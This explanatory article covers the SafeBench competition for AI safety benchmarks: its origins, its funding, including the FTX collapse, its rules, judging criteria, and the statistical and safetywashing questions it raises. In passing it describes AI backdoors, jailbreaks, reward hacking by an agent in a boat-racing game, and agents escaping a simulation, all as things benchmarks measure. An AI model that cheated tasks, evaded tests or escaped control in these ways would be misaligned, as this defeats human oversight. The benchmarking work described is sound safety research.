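# The SafeBench competition of the Center for AI Safety: origins, announcement and design

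## What is SafeBench, and where did it come from?

SafeBench was a prize competition for new benchmarks that measure the safety of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, opened it on 25 March 2024 and took entries until 25 February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt, provided the $250,000 in prize money. In its launch post, *$250K in Prizes* (2024), CAIS asked for benchmarks that "empirically assess AI safety". It received nearly a hundred entries, and eight won, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025).

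A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems and track the field's progress. One well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers subjects from law to physics. Its test set has 14,042 questions, according to the *Competition Rules* of another contest for benchmark designers. A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly, and because each question has four options, blind guessing scores about 25%. MMLU measures knowledge and reasoning. A safety benchmark works the same way but measures a different property, such as how often an attacker can trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

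CAIS formed in April 2022 and had five employees that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile based on the group's tax filing. It does its own safety research and tries to draw other researchers into the subject through workshops, competitions, a fellowship for philosophers and free access to a computing cluster. Its director is Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who helped create MMLU and several other widely used benchmarks.

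Schmidt Sciences had its own interest in measuring AI safety. Its AI Safety Science programme funds research into methods of testing large language models, and CAIS supplies the researchers with computing power. When Schmidt Sciences announced the programme's first projects, it said that "current safety benchmarks are limited".

### Why pay for benchmarks?

*Devising ML Metrics*, an undated Center for AI Safety (CAIS) essay on machine learning (ML), begins with the sentence "Metrics drive the ML field." Hendrycks wrote it, and Thomas Woodside, the group's first employee, helped to draft it in 2022. The essay argues that if researchers work on what they can measure, anyone who wants them to work on a neglected problem has to supply a way to measure it. That means defining metrics that "correlate with progress on the problems we care about" and turning them into benchmarks that other people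 can run. CAIS still used this reasoning in 2025, when its page announcing the SafeBench winners opened its account of the contest with almost the same sentence as the essay.

CAIS doesn't really defend the first step. It assumes that anyone in the field will recognise that metrics attract effort, which seems fair. MMLU itself became one of the standard scores that developers reported with each new language model. But MMLU rewards more capable models, which developers wanted anyway. Its success shows that a benchmark can focus an effort that is already well funded, but it is weak evidence on whether a benchmark can also create interest in a property that doesn't help sell products.

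The word "correlate" is important here too, because a metric that doesn't track safety could attract researchers just as well as one that does, and misdirect their work. The computer scientist David Patterson made the point in a line that CAIS used in its 2022 advertising: "For better or for worse, benchmarks shape a field." Hendrycks accepts a version of this worry in the essay, acknowledging that researchers can exploit a benchmark's quirks without getting closer to solving the underlying problem, and that even a perfect score achieved honestly may leave that problem unsolved.

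Good benchmarks are also rare. In the essay, Hendrycks explains that a benchmark needs six things, including ease of use, low cost, a connection to a real problem and resistance to gaming. He argues that their effects multiply, so a serious failure on any one of them can leave the benchmark with no influence. For instance, a hypothetical benchmark with a 70% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements would meet them all only about 12% of the time. Researchers also prefer to report results on the benchmarks that everyone else reports, which makes popular benchmarks more popular. The result is a power law, in which a few benchmarks get most of the attention and the rest get very little.

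If that's right, an open contest is a sensible way to spend money, because it buys many attempts at once and nobody has to guess which one will be good. The same reasoning also implies that most winners will have little influence, however careful the judges are.

### The 2022 contest

CAIS first tried this in late October 2022, with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members and donors care about AI risk.) "ML Safety lacks good benchmarks", the group wrote, and it promised to award at least $100,000 in total and up to $500,000, depending on the quality of the entries. The sixth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, where CAIS also advertised the contest, listed prizes of $50,000 for a good idea and $100,000 for an outstanding one. The full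 $500,000 would therefore have paid for five to ten winners.

These prizes were for benchmark ideas, so entrants needed no dataset or code, although CAIS noted that some empirical testing would make the judges' work easier. Entrants could submit a full research paper, but a brief write-up was enough if it made the case for the benchmark and explained concretely how to build it. CAIS said it might give teams with especially promising proposals engineering help and further funding for data collection so that they could build the benchmark.

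This looks generous, but it fits Hendrycks's view in *Devising ML Metrics* that most of the intellectual difficulty lies in finding an idea that will work as a benchmark, and that producing the dataset afterwards is "mostly grunt work". On that view, it makes sense to pay for the idea before the dataset exists. The risk is that an idea can look excellent on two pages but prove unworkable once somebody tries to write the test questions, and the judges would have had to spot this from the pitch alone.

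The three judges were Hendrycks; Paul Christiano, who had pioneered the training of AI systems on human feedback; and Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The contest was to stay open until 31 August 2023, which gave entrants about ten months. CAIS sorted the ideas it wanted into four categories, which it would use again in 2024. It said it was looking for benchmarks that would help research to reduce "existential risks from AI", meaning risks to the survival or long-term future of humanity.

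One commenter on the post liked the size of the prizes. The commenter wrote that earlier prizes in the effective altruism community had drawn little work from outsiders, but had generally been too small to show whether prizes could attract such work. In the commenter's view, offering $100,000 for a write-up would have been a better test.

Shortly before the contest opened, the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter listed six other prizes and announced "a new $500,000 benchmarking competition" to come. CAIS hosted the first two prizes in the table below. The newsletter doesn't name an organiser for the forecasting and uncertainty prizes, but CAIS very probably ran them too, since both had websites on mlsafety.org, the domain it used for its benchmark contest.

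| Prize | Money on offer | What it rewarded | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML Safety Workshop prizes | $100,000 | The best papers, and papers that analysed their own bearing on catastrophic risk | CAIS |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Detecting hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger in a neural network | CAIS, with academic partners |
| Forecasting prize | $625,000 | Models that predict world events | Very probably CAIS |
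| Uncertainty estimation prize | $100,000 | Models that recognise morally ambiguous situations | Very probably CAIS |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | Tasks on which larger models do worse | A separate group of researchers |
| AI Worldview Prize | $15,000 to $1.5 million per award | Work that tests the FTX Future Fund's assumptions about AI | FTX Future Fund |

The forecasting prize shows how prizes usually build on benchmarks. It used Autocast, a set of questions about future events such as elections, conflicts and epidemics. On the yes-or-no questions, the best model in the original paper got 65% right, compared with 92% for human experts and 50% for random guessing. The gap between the model and the experts showed how much room there was for improvement, and the prize money went to whoever closed it. The Trojan and uncertainty competitions worked similarly. All of these competitions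 needed an existing benchmark, and the benchmark contest was an attempt to get more benchmarks made. The most similar competition in the table is the Inverse Scaling Prize, which also paid people to devise tests.

The four prizes that CAIS ran, or very probably ran, total $875,000, and the benchmark contest could have raised that to almost $1.4 million. CAIS spent $816,760 in total in 2022. Nearly all of its revenue that year came from donations, so prizes on this scale depended on donors. The donor for the benchmark contest was the FTX Future Fund, through its regranting program, which gave outside individuals budgets to hand out on the fund's behalf.

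### FTX collapses

The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange once worth $32 billion. On 11 November 2022, about two weeks after CAIS posted its call for ideas, FTX filed for bankruptcy amid allegations of fraud. The bankruptcy affected much more than this contest. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations with some connection to AI, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), which takes the figures from The New York Times.

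CAIS cancelled the benchmark contest. The clearest record is an exchange in the comments under the original post. A reader asked whether the competition was still open, since its website was down. One commenter replied that the organisers had cancelled it, probably for lack of money, and another confirmed that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded". A further commenter suggested marking the contest as closed on all the forums that had advertised it.

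That would have helped, because word travelled slowly. In the second week of January 2023, two months after the bankruptcy, a weekly newsletter called the ML Safety Report still told its readers, in an issue titled *Robustness and Evolution*, that the competition was underway, with $500,000 to win and "a lot of interesting ideas" already out. It also called the contest "SafeBench". The October post doesn't use that name, but this item shows that people were using it for the first contest more than a year before the second one opened. (Two unrelated benchmarks have the same name: Xu et al. (2022), in *SafeBench*, test self-driving cars, and Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBench*, test multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.)

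CAIS still had trouble with FTX after losing the prize money. On 25 October 2023 the bankrupt company, now under new management and trying to trace assets that had left it before the collapse, asked a Delaware court to let it subpoena CAIS. FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), and it wanted information about the payments and any contracts behind them.

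Cause IQ puts CAIS's total assets at the end of 2022 at $5.9 million, so a demand for all $6.5 million of the FTX money would have exceeded everything the group then owned. These figures don't show whether FTX supplied nearly all of CAIS's $6.66 million in revenue that year. Cause IQ also lists two undated grants from the Good Ventures Foundation, of $5.2 million and $4 million. If either counted towards 2022, most of the FTX money can't have been in that year's revenue.

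It is unclear how the matter ended for CAIS. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post that quotes the court examiner's findings, more than 50 nonprofits paid the FTX estate a total of about $70 million without being sued. The estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of pursuing, but that can hardly have applied to CAIS's $6.5 million.

### The second attempt

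CAIS revived the idea on 25 March 2024, this time with backing from Schmidt Sciences and a prize pool of $250,000, half the old maximum. It published *$250K in Prizes* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the AI safety community. On 11 April it briefly repeated the news near the end of its *AI Safety Newsletter #33*, an issue mostly about AI and biological weapons. The newsletter is for readers with no technical background, so the notice probably did more to publicize the competition than to recruit entrants.

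Neither announcement mentions the 2022 contest, but the new contest kept its name, its four categories, and Hendrycks as a judge. CAIS dropped the references to existential risk. It had previously asked for benchmarks that would help reduce such risks, and now asked for ones that assess "AI safety", a phrase broad enough to cover both a chatbot that gives in to a rude prompt and a system that escapes human control. CAIS gave no reason for the change, which made the contest easier to enter for researchers who work on present-day security problems and have no particular view about human extinction.

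The other large change was that a promising idea no longer qualified by itself. CAIS now required a finished paper, or a thorough write-up with source code, so entrants themselves had to do what Hendrycks had called grunt work before they knew whether they would win anything.

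## What could be entered, by whom, and for what prize?

The rules of SafeBench fit on about a page. In the launch post, the Center for AI Safety named four categories of benchmark, eight prizes and three dates, and described in a few lines what entrants had to submit. It referred entrants to the contest's website for guidelines, example ideas and answers to common questions.

### The four categories

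CAIS took its categories, in places word for word, from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which predates CAIS. The paper lists safety problems that it presents as ready for research and sorts them into four groups. Its four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI.

| Category | CAIS's wording in 2024 | How Hendrycks and colleagues put it differently |
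| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Systems that are "reliable in the face of adversaries and highly unusual situations" | They also list "Black Swan events" |
| Monitoring | Ways to "detect malicious use, monitor predictions, and discover unexpected model functionality" | No difference |
| Alignment | Models that "represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values" | They write "hard-to-specify" |
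| Safety Applications | Machine learning that helps "to address broader risks related to how ML systems are handled" | They give cyberattacks as an example |

(A Black Swan is a rare, unforeseen event with a huge impact.) The paper calls the last group both "External Safety" and "Systemic Safety", and CAIS renamed it Safety Applications for its contests. CAIS gave cybersecurity and forecasting as examples of it in *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* but dropped them in 2024, so a newcomer who read only the new announcement would have had trouble guessing what the category covered.

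The paper's history may also explain why CAIS left existential risk out of the 2024 announcement. Hendrycks co-wrote a later post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which CAIS recommended to entrants in 2022. It explains that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post revisits many of the same problems and argues that each bears on human survival. If CAIS wanted academics to enter in 2024, it had the same reason to leave the subject out.

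Robustness covers both accidents and attacks. For accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to stop for a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden but ignore one on a shirt, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A benchmark could gather or simulate many such scenes and compare the car's error rate on them with its error rate on ordinary roads.

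The authors think research on attacks relies too much on one simplification. Most studies let the attacker change an input *x* only to *x* + *δ*, where the ℓp norm of *δ*, a standard measure of its size, stays below a small limit *ε*. For an image, such changes are usually hard for a person to notice. Real attackers have no reason to respect this limit. For example, someone could rotate a copyrighted picture to get it past a filter. A good benchmark for this category would therefore include plainly visible attacks and some attacks the defenders had not seen before.

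Monitoring aims to help the people who run a system notice when something is wrong. One part is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days to which a model gives a 70% chance of rain. Another is finding behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, so that a face-recognition system guarding a building works normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. To build a benchmark for this, researchers could plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and score detection methods on how well they tell the two apart.

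Monitoring, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, also includes searching for harmful abilities that developers don't know their model has. They propose a constantly updated set of tests for abilities such as running malicious code or writing convincing falsehoods. This would be a dangerous-capability benchmark, where a higher score means more risk.

Alignment starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Designers give a system a measurable target, such as clicks or a game score, and the system may raise that number in ways they never intended. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent scored highly without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. A benchmark could set tasks in which cheating is easier than honest work and count how often an agent cheats. CAIS later built such a benchmark, CheatBench, released in September 2026. It covers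 ten kinds of work, including mathematics and coding, according to *AI Safety Research*, CAIS's list of its papers.

Safety Applications covers uses of AI that make the surroundings of AI systems safer. One example is computer security, since an attacker who breaks into ordinary software may gain control of the AI system that runs on it. A benchmark could have a model predict the next stages of a cyberattack, and score its warnings by how early they come, the share that are correct (precision) and the share of attacks they catch (recall). Another is forecasting for political leaders and military commanders. A benchmark could give a model only the information available before a historical turning point and have it predict what happens next.

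Hendrycks and colleagues want this security research to stick to "clearly defensive" techniques. A test of how well a model breaks into computers therefore doesn't belong in Safety Applications as they conceived it, though it would fit under Monitoring as a check for harmful abilities.

The categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues treat honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes, as a Monitoring problem, because the people who oversee a model need to trust its reports. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* puts honesty under Alignment. An entrant with a lie-detection benchmark could have picked either category, and the choice probably mattered little, since CAIS didn't promise any category a share of the prizes.

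It was less clear what fell outside all four categories. The 2021 paper treats privacy and fairness as related fields with their own research, but it also lists fairness among the values that a model ought to learn. Someone with a benchmark for racial bias in chatbots would have had to argue that it measured Alignment. The categories were broad enough for specialists in security, ethics and forecasting to enter the same contest, so the judges had to rank entries as different as a stop-sign test and a lie detector.

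### Eight prizes, eleven months

CAIS divided the $250,000 prize pool into three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

Each prize was small compared with the work of building a benchmark, which can take a team months. With nearly a hundred entries, the pool came to a little over $2,500 per entry. According to the Center for AI Safety, one of the $50,000 prizes went to a paper with 27 authors, which is about $1,850 each if split evenly. One of the $20,000 prizes went to a sole author. Sums like these can reward people who were already building a benchmark, or persuade someone who was undecided, but they are unlikely to have paid for many projects from start to finish.

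Entrants had eleven months, until 25 February 2025, and CAIS promised to name the winners two months later, on 25 April. Eleven months was probably enough for even a team that started after the announcement to design and build a benchmark and test a few models on it. Other researchers could have been using a benchmark released in spring 2024 for a year before the winners were named, compared with about two months for one released in February 2025. If the judges gave any weight to uptake, the schedule favoured early entries.

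### New work only

CAIS barred any benchmark released before the contest opened. Two of its own benchmarks show where the line fell. HarmBench, which tests how well language models refuse harmful requests under attack, came out on 6 February 2024. WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, followed on 5 March. Both were the kind of thing SafeBench was looking for, and both were a few weeks too early. (Hendrycks co-wrote them, so they would have been awkward entries in any case.)

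A benchmark released after the competition opened could enter even if its creators had already published it as a paper. Entering therefore took academics little extra work, since they could submit work they had written for a conference. For the same reason, an entry is weak evidence that the contest caused the work. A team that started in 2023 and released its benchmark in April 2024 was eligible, although SafeBench could hardly have influenced what the team built.

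CAIS could have avoided this by accepting only unpublished benchmarks, but would probably have lost many of the best ones. AI researchers tend to post papers as soon as they finish them, and few would hold one back for most of a year for a chance at $20,000.

In the announcement, CAIS set no limits on entrants' age, country or employer, and referred them to its terms and conditions. It also didn't say there whether judges and their colleagues could compete. Two of the judges, Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, co-wrote AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents will carry out malicious tasks. AgentHarm appeared in October 2024 and so met the date rule, but it isn't among the winners.

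### Papers and code

Entrants could submit a paper on their benchmark if they had published it after the launch. Anyone else could submit a thorough write-up with source code, and CAIS provided a sample. The write-up option mattered most to students and people outside universities, who may have a good benchmark but not want to spend months getting it into a conference. Code seems to have counted in the judging too, since *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online directory of contests, lists the inclusion of code among the criteria.

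In 2022, a reader responded to the call for ideas with eleven suggestions of a line or two each, including a test of whether an agent tries to break out of a simulation. A brief pitch for any of them could have been a valid entry. To enter that test in 2024, the reader would have had to build the simulation and write the code that detects an escape.

Requiring a working benchmark keeps out unworkable ideas, but also excludes some people with sound ones. For example, a philosopher with a promising test of moral reasoning who couldn't program would have needed to find a programmer before entering.

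### Public data

By default, CAIS required entrants to make their code and dataset public on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anyone can then run the benchmark, check how it computes scores and look for mistakes in the questions. Researchers are also more likely to adopt a benchmark they can download for free.

But publishing a test can make it less reliable, because developers train language models on text from the web. If the questions and answers end up in the training data, a model may score well because it has already seen them. Benchmark designers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret, but CAIS made no provision for that in the announcement. The rule suits Robustness least, because Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to study attacks that defenders don't know about beforehand, and any defender can prepare for attacks posted on GitHub.

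CAIS allowed one exception. If an entry dealt with a dangerous capability, CAIS would decide case by case whether to release the dataset. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous may have to include the correct answers, and publishing them could help the people the test is meant to guard against. The exception mentioned data but not code, although the code may be the dangerous part of a hacking benchmark, since a working attack is a program. Entrants could not know in advance what CAIS would decide. CAIS later reported that the papers, code and datasets of all eight winners were public, including those of two hacking benchmarks and one on laboratory biology.

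## How were entries judged?

Four judges chose the winners: Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Mark Greaves of AI2050, and Dan Hendrycks, the only one who had also judged the 2022 contest. Kolter, Li and Hendrycks had all published research on attacks against AI models, so the panel knew Robustness particularly well.

Three of the four judges had ties to the sponsor. Greaves came from AI2050, a Schmidt programme that funds AI researchers, and in early 2025 Schmidt Sciences named Kolter and Li as grantees of its AI safety programme. Neither *$250K in Prizes* nor the Center for AI Safety's page announcing the winners contains a rule on when a judge must step aside. These ties are not evidence that anyone judged unfairly.

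### The criteria

The fullest list of criteria, in the online directory *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, has six: clear assessment of safety, benefit from progress on the benchmark, fine-grained scores, ease of evaluation, suitable difficulty, and included code. When CAIS announced the winners, it said the judges had used "several criteria" and named three (clarity, benefit and ease of evaluation) but gave no weights.

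The directory describes each criterion in only a few words, but most of the criteria match advice in the Center for AI Safety essay *Devising ML Metrics*. Hendrycks wrote the essay and was also a judge, so it is probably the best guide to what the criteria meant.

Hendrycks thinks clear evaluation may matter more than anything else. He tells designers to use the field's standard metric unless they have a very good reason not to. Most people understand 70% accuracy, but few could interpret a cross-entropy loss of 1.8, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the right answer. Accuracy also has a clear minimum and maximum, so a newcomer can see how much room for improvement is left. Hendrycks recommends reporting human performance too, and avoiding human graders because they are expensive and academics need an ethics board's approval to use them.

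He also wants each benchmark to have one overall score. If a benchmark has eight subcategories, its designers should average their scores, because researchers prefer to report one number and readers won't remember a dozen.

Summarizing performance in a single score is harder for safety than for knowledge, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusing harmful ones but is useless. The benchmark's designer can add a separate score for helpfulness or combine the two, which requires deciding how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

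Hendrycks advises designers to make sure that current models score low. If models already score 90%, researchers will assume there isn't much left to do, so the designer should cut the parts that models have solved. But the task can't be hopeless either, so the paper introducing the benchmark should include a trivial method and a better one to show that progress is possible.

A high starting score can be misleading in security, however. If a filter stops 90% of attacks and an attacker can keep trying new ones, the attacker will need about ten attempts on average to get through. A judge who applied the advice mechanically might still call a benchmark with a 90% score nearly solved. Removing the easy cases causes the opposite problem, since a model may fail most of the remaining cases and still behave well in almost all ordinary use.

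To decide whether progress would be beneficial, a judge has to ask whether a method that raises the score would also help outside the test. Hendrycks advises building in many sources of variability, such as multiple environments, writers and kinds of attack. Generating more examples with the same procedure doesn't achieve this. For example, a thousand jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse) made from one template amount to little more than one test, because a developer can defeat them all by teaching the model to recognise the template.

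The code criterion is mostly about convenience. Researchers may give up on a benchmark they can't work out how to run, so Hendrycks asks for clean code and good documentation. He also warns against software packages that some companies ban for security reasons, and against combining language, vision and game-playing in one benchmark, since few researchers can work on all three.

### How many test items are enough?

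In the essay, Hendrycks says a benchmark's scores should be fine-grained enough to "reliably detect a 1% improvement", which usually takes at least a few thousand test items.

Suppose a model answers *n* questions and gets a share *p* of them right. If the questions are a random sample of those the designer might have asked, the standard error of the score, which is roughly how far luck tends to move it, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.5, this comes to one percentage point with 2,500 questions and about eight points with 40. (Two of the winners, Cybench and CVE-Bench, have 40 tasks each.)

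Comparing two models is harder, because luck affects both scores. If each model answered its own random set of 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so a one-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. A one-point gain would need about 19,000 questions per model to reach statistical significance at the usual 95% level.

Researchers normally give both models the same questions, so only the questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong help determine which is better. Suppose only the new model is right on 3% of a test's questions, and only the old model is right on 2%. The new model then scores one percentage point higher. With 2,500 questions, the standard error of that gain is √((0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01²)/2,500), or about 0.45 points, so the gain is more than twice the standard error. Hendrycks's few thousand items are therefore about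 right for comparing similar models on the same questions, but too few if the models disagree often.

A 40-task benchmark can't detect a 1% improvement, because each task is worth 2.5 points, but it can detect large gains. Suppose one model solves 20 tasks and another solves the same 20 plus eight more. If the models were equally good, each of those eight tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, and all eight would favour the second model only once in 256 tries.

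Designers can also get more information from each task by giving partial credit. The Center for AI Safety noted that Cybench breaks its tasks into subtasks "for finer-grained evaluation". This helps if the subtasks measure how far a model got on a task it failed. But subtasks of the same task aren't independent, so 40 tasks with five subtasks each provide less information than 200 separate tasks.

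### Separating safety from capabilities

In the launch post, CAIS stressed that benchmarks must "clearly delineate safety and capabilities" to encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general advances.

The reasoning comes from *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, including *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. The series uses the term "capabilities externalities" for side effects of safety research that make models more capable in general. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. Safety research that also speeds up progress in capabilities could therefore leave the world no safer, even if it solves its intended problem.

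In the post, Hendrycks and his co-author consider how much general progress would help with the safety problem in each research area, and how much work on that problem would contribute to general progress. For example, they prefer working on honesty to working on truthfulness. A model is truthful if what it says is true, so one way to make it more truthful is to teach it more facts, which is ordinary capabilities research. Honesty only requires the model to say what it believes. They are similarly wary of training models on people's preferences about tasks such as writing summaries, because "humans prefer smarter models". By contrast, teaching a model to avoid gaining unnecessary power would restrict its options and probably make it slightly less capable.

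These arguments are plausible, but it's easy to make plausible arguments for the other side. Robustness can seem separate from capabilities, because resistance to poison doesn't make a person smarter, but it can also seem like a capability, because a self-driving car that can't handle unusual situations drives poorly. A judge who had only an entrant's verbal argument could have accepted either view.

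### Measuring the overlap

In July 2024, four months after SafeBench opened, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing such arguments with a measurement. Nine of the paper's twelve authors worked at CAIS, and Hendrycks came up with the idea. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

*Safetywashing* compiled the scores of many language models on 12 tests of general capabilities, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense, into a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. It rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is the rescaled table and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, a model's capabilities score is its entry in *B* · *PC*₁.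 This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, because models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

They then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order for safety as for capabilities, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capabilities test. They classed correlations below 40% as low.

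| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
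| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that a computer has optimised | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the paper were closely tied to capabilities. A developer could raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, but bigger models tended to be more sycophantic. Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, had helped create ETHICS, so the finding counted against his own work. Among the judges' other projects, AdvGLUE, a set of altered language questions that Li co-wrote, had a 65.5% correlation with capabilities. Kolter, another judge, had co-written the GCG attack.

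The paper's best example of how to fix a benchmark concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(*a* − *c*)²] + E[*a*(1 − *a*)]

Here *c* is the model's confidence in an answer, *a* is how often the model is right at that confidence, and E is the average over answers. The left-hand part is calibration error, and the other part shrinks as a model gets more accurate.

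A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has zero calibration error, as does one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score makes the more accurate model look much better calibrated. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used the square root of the calibration part alone.

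They recommend that designers report the correlation for every new safety benchmark and build benchmarks for which it is low. They don't think publishing instructions for proper use is enough. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure anyway.

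SafeBench entrants had about seven months to act on this before the deadline. CAIS didn't ask for a correlation or set a maximum in its launch post, so the judges had to decide what counted as a clear separation.

### Is correlation a good test?

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero with any other measure.

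A benchmark can correlate highly with capabilities and still measure something important. If more capable models do cause fewer accidents, a good accident benchmark should show it. Ren and colleagues would reply that the problem will then shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. That seems right for deciding what research to fund next, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether today's model is safe enough to use.

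The figures are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 70%. Many of the models came from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The 40% cutoff can separate ETHICS from GCG, but a judge shouldn't have used it to reject an entry at 45% while accepting one at 35%.

Correlations also change as models do. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the language models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capabilities, though by 2024 its correlation with them was 81.5%. They advise rechecking correlations as training methods change.

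In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a very weak model may look secure because it cannot follow an attacker's instructions. Small models might also fail every task, and including them would then show little about how safety varies among the models people use.

Dangerous-capability benchmarks are the hardest case. WMDP's correlation of −87.5% is almost as far from zero as any in the table, so its biology questions measure nearly the same thing as a general exam, with the sign reversed. Ren and colleagues say such benchmarks aren't prone to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve its safety score by making the model generally more capable and has to remove or block the hazardous knowledge instead. This is a good defence if researchers use the benchmark to test safeguards. But it is a capabilities benchmark if they use it to compare models' knowledge, and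 the launch post doesn't explain how its demand to separate safety from capabilities applies in that case.

### What the criteria leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and made ten recommendations based on how engineers handle risk in other fields. It came out after SafeBench had ended, but it is a useful check on the judges' criteria.

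| What the review recommends | Do the SafeBench criteria ask for it? |
| --- | --- |
| State which risks the benchmark leaves out | No |
| Search for new kinds of failure | No |
| Treat known machine learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety problems | No, though the Robustness category invites it |
| Estimate how often failures would happen in real use | No |
| Justify any scale of how serious a failure is | No |
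| Measure and report uncertainty | Partly, since fine-grained scores need enough test items |
| Define the kind of safety in question, and whose values it reflects | Partly, under clear assessment |
| Record model versions, settings and random seeds | Partly, under included code |
| Base the test on how people really use AI | Partly, under benefit of progress |
| Keep revising the benchmark with help from the people affected | No |

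In their review, Yu and colleagues mainly criticize pass/fail scoring. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases in which a model passes or fails. One of their examples is JailBreakV, which won a SafeBench prize. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their thresholds.

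Engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 2% of harmful requests, but one produces insults and the other produces working computer viruses. A pass/fail benchmark would give them the same score. The score also leaves out how often people make such requests. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would comply with about two harmful requests a day if one conversation in 10,000 contained one, and about 200 if one in 100 did.

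Hendrycks's advice favours a standard metric and a single average, which Yu and colleagues object to. They criticise HarmBench, which Hendrycks and Li co-wrote, for combining very different kinds of harm into one attack success rate. The two sides mostly want benchmarks for different purposes. A single percentage is very useful to a researcher checking whether a new defence beats an old one, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know what the failures are and how often its users will meet them. SafeBench was a contest meant to stimulate research, so it had good reason to favour the single percentage, but a benchmark could meet all six criteria and still be of little help to the company.

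They also disagree about updates. Yu and colleagues want designers to keep revising their benchmarks as people find new uses and new dangers. Hendrycks thinks frequent updates are counterproductive because they stop researchers from comparing new results with old ones. For jailbreaks, where attackers constantly change their methods, Yu and colleagues seem to have the better case, although designers could keep an old version available for comparison. Hendrycks still wants designers to watch for researchers who game the benchmark after publication, and to set a better example with their own work. However, none of the six criteria covers who will maintain a benchmark after it wins.

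## What did the competition receive, and what did it reward?

SafeBench received nearly a hundred entries. Robustness was the most popular category, probably because many researchers were already studying attacks on language models when the contest opened, and anyone with a recent enough paper could enter it. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that 120 researchers had registered by the end of 2024, about two months before the deadline.

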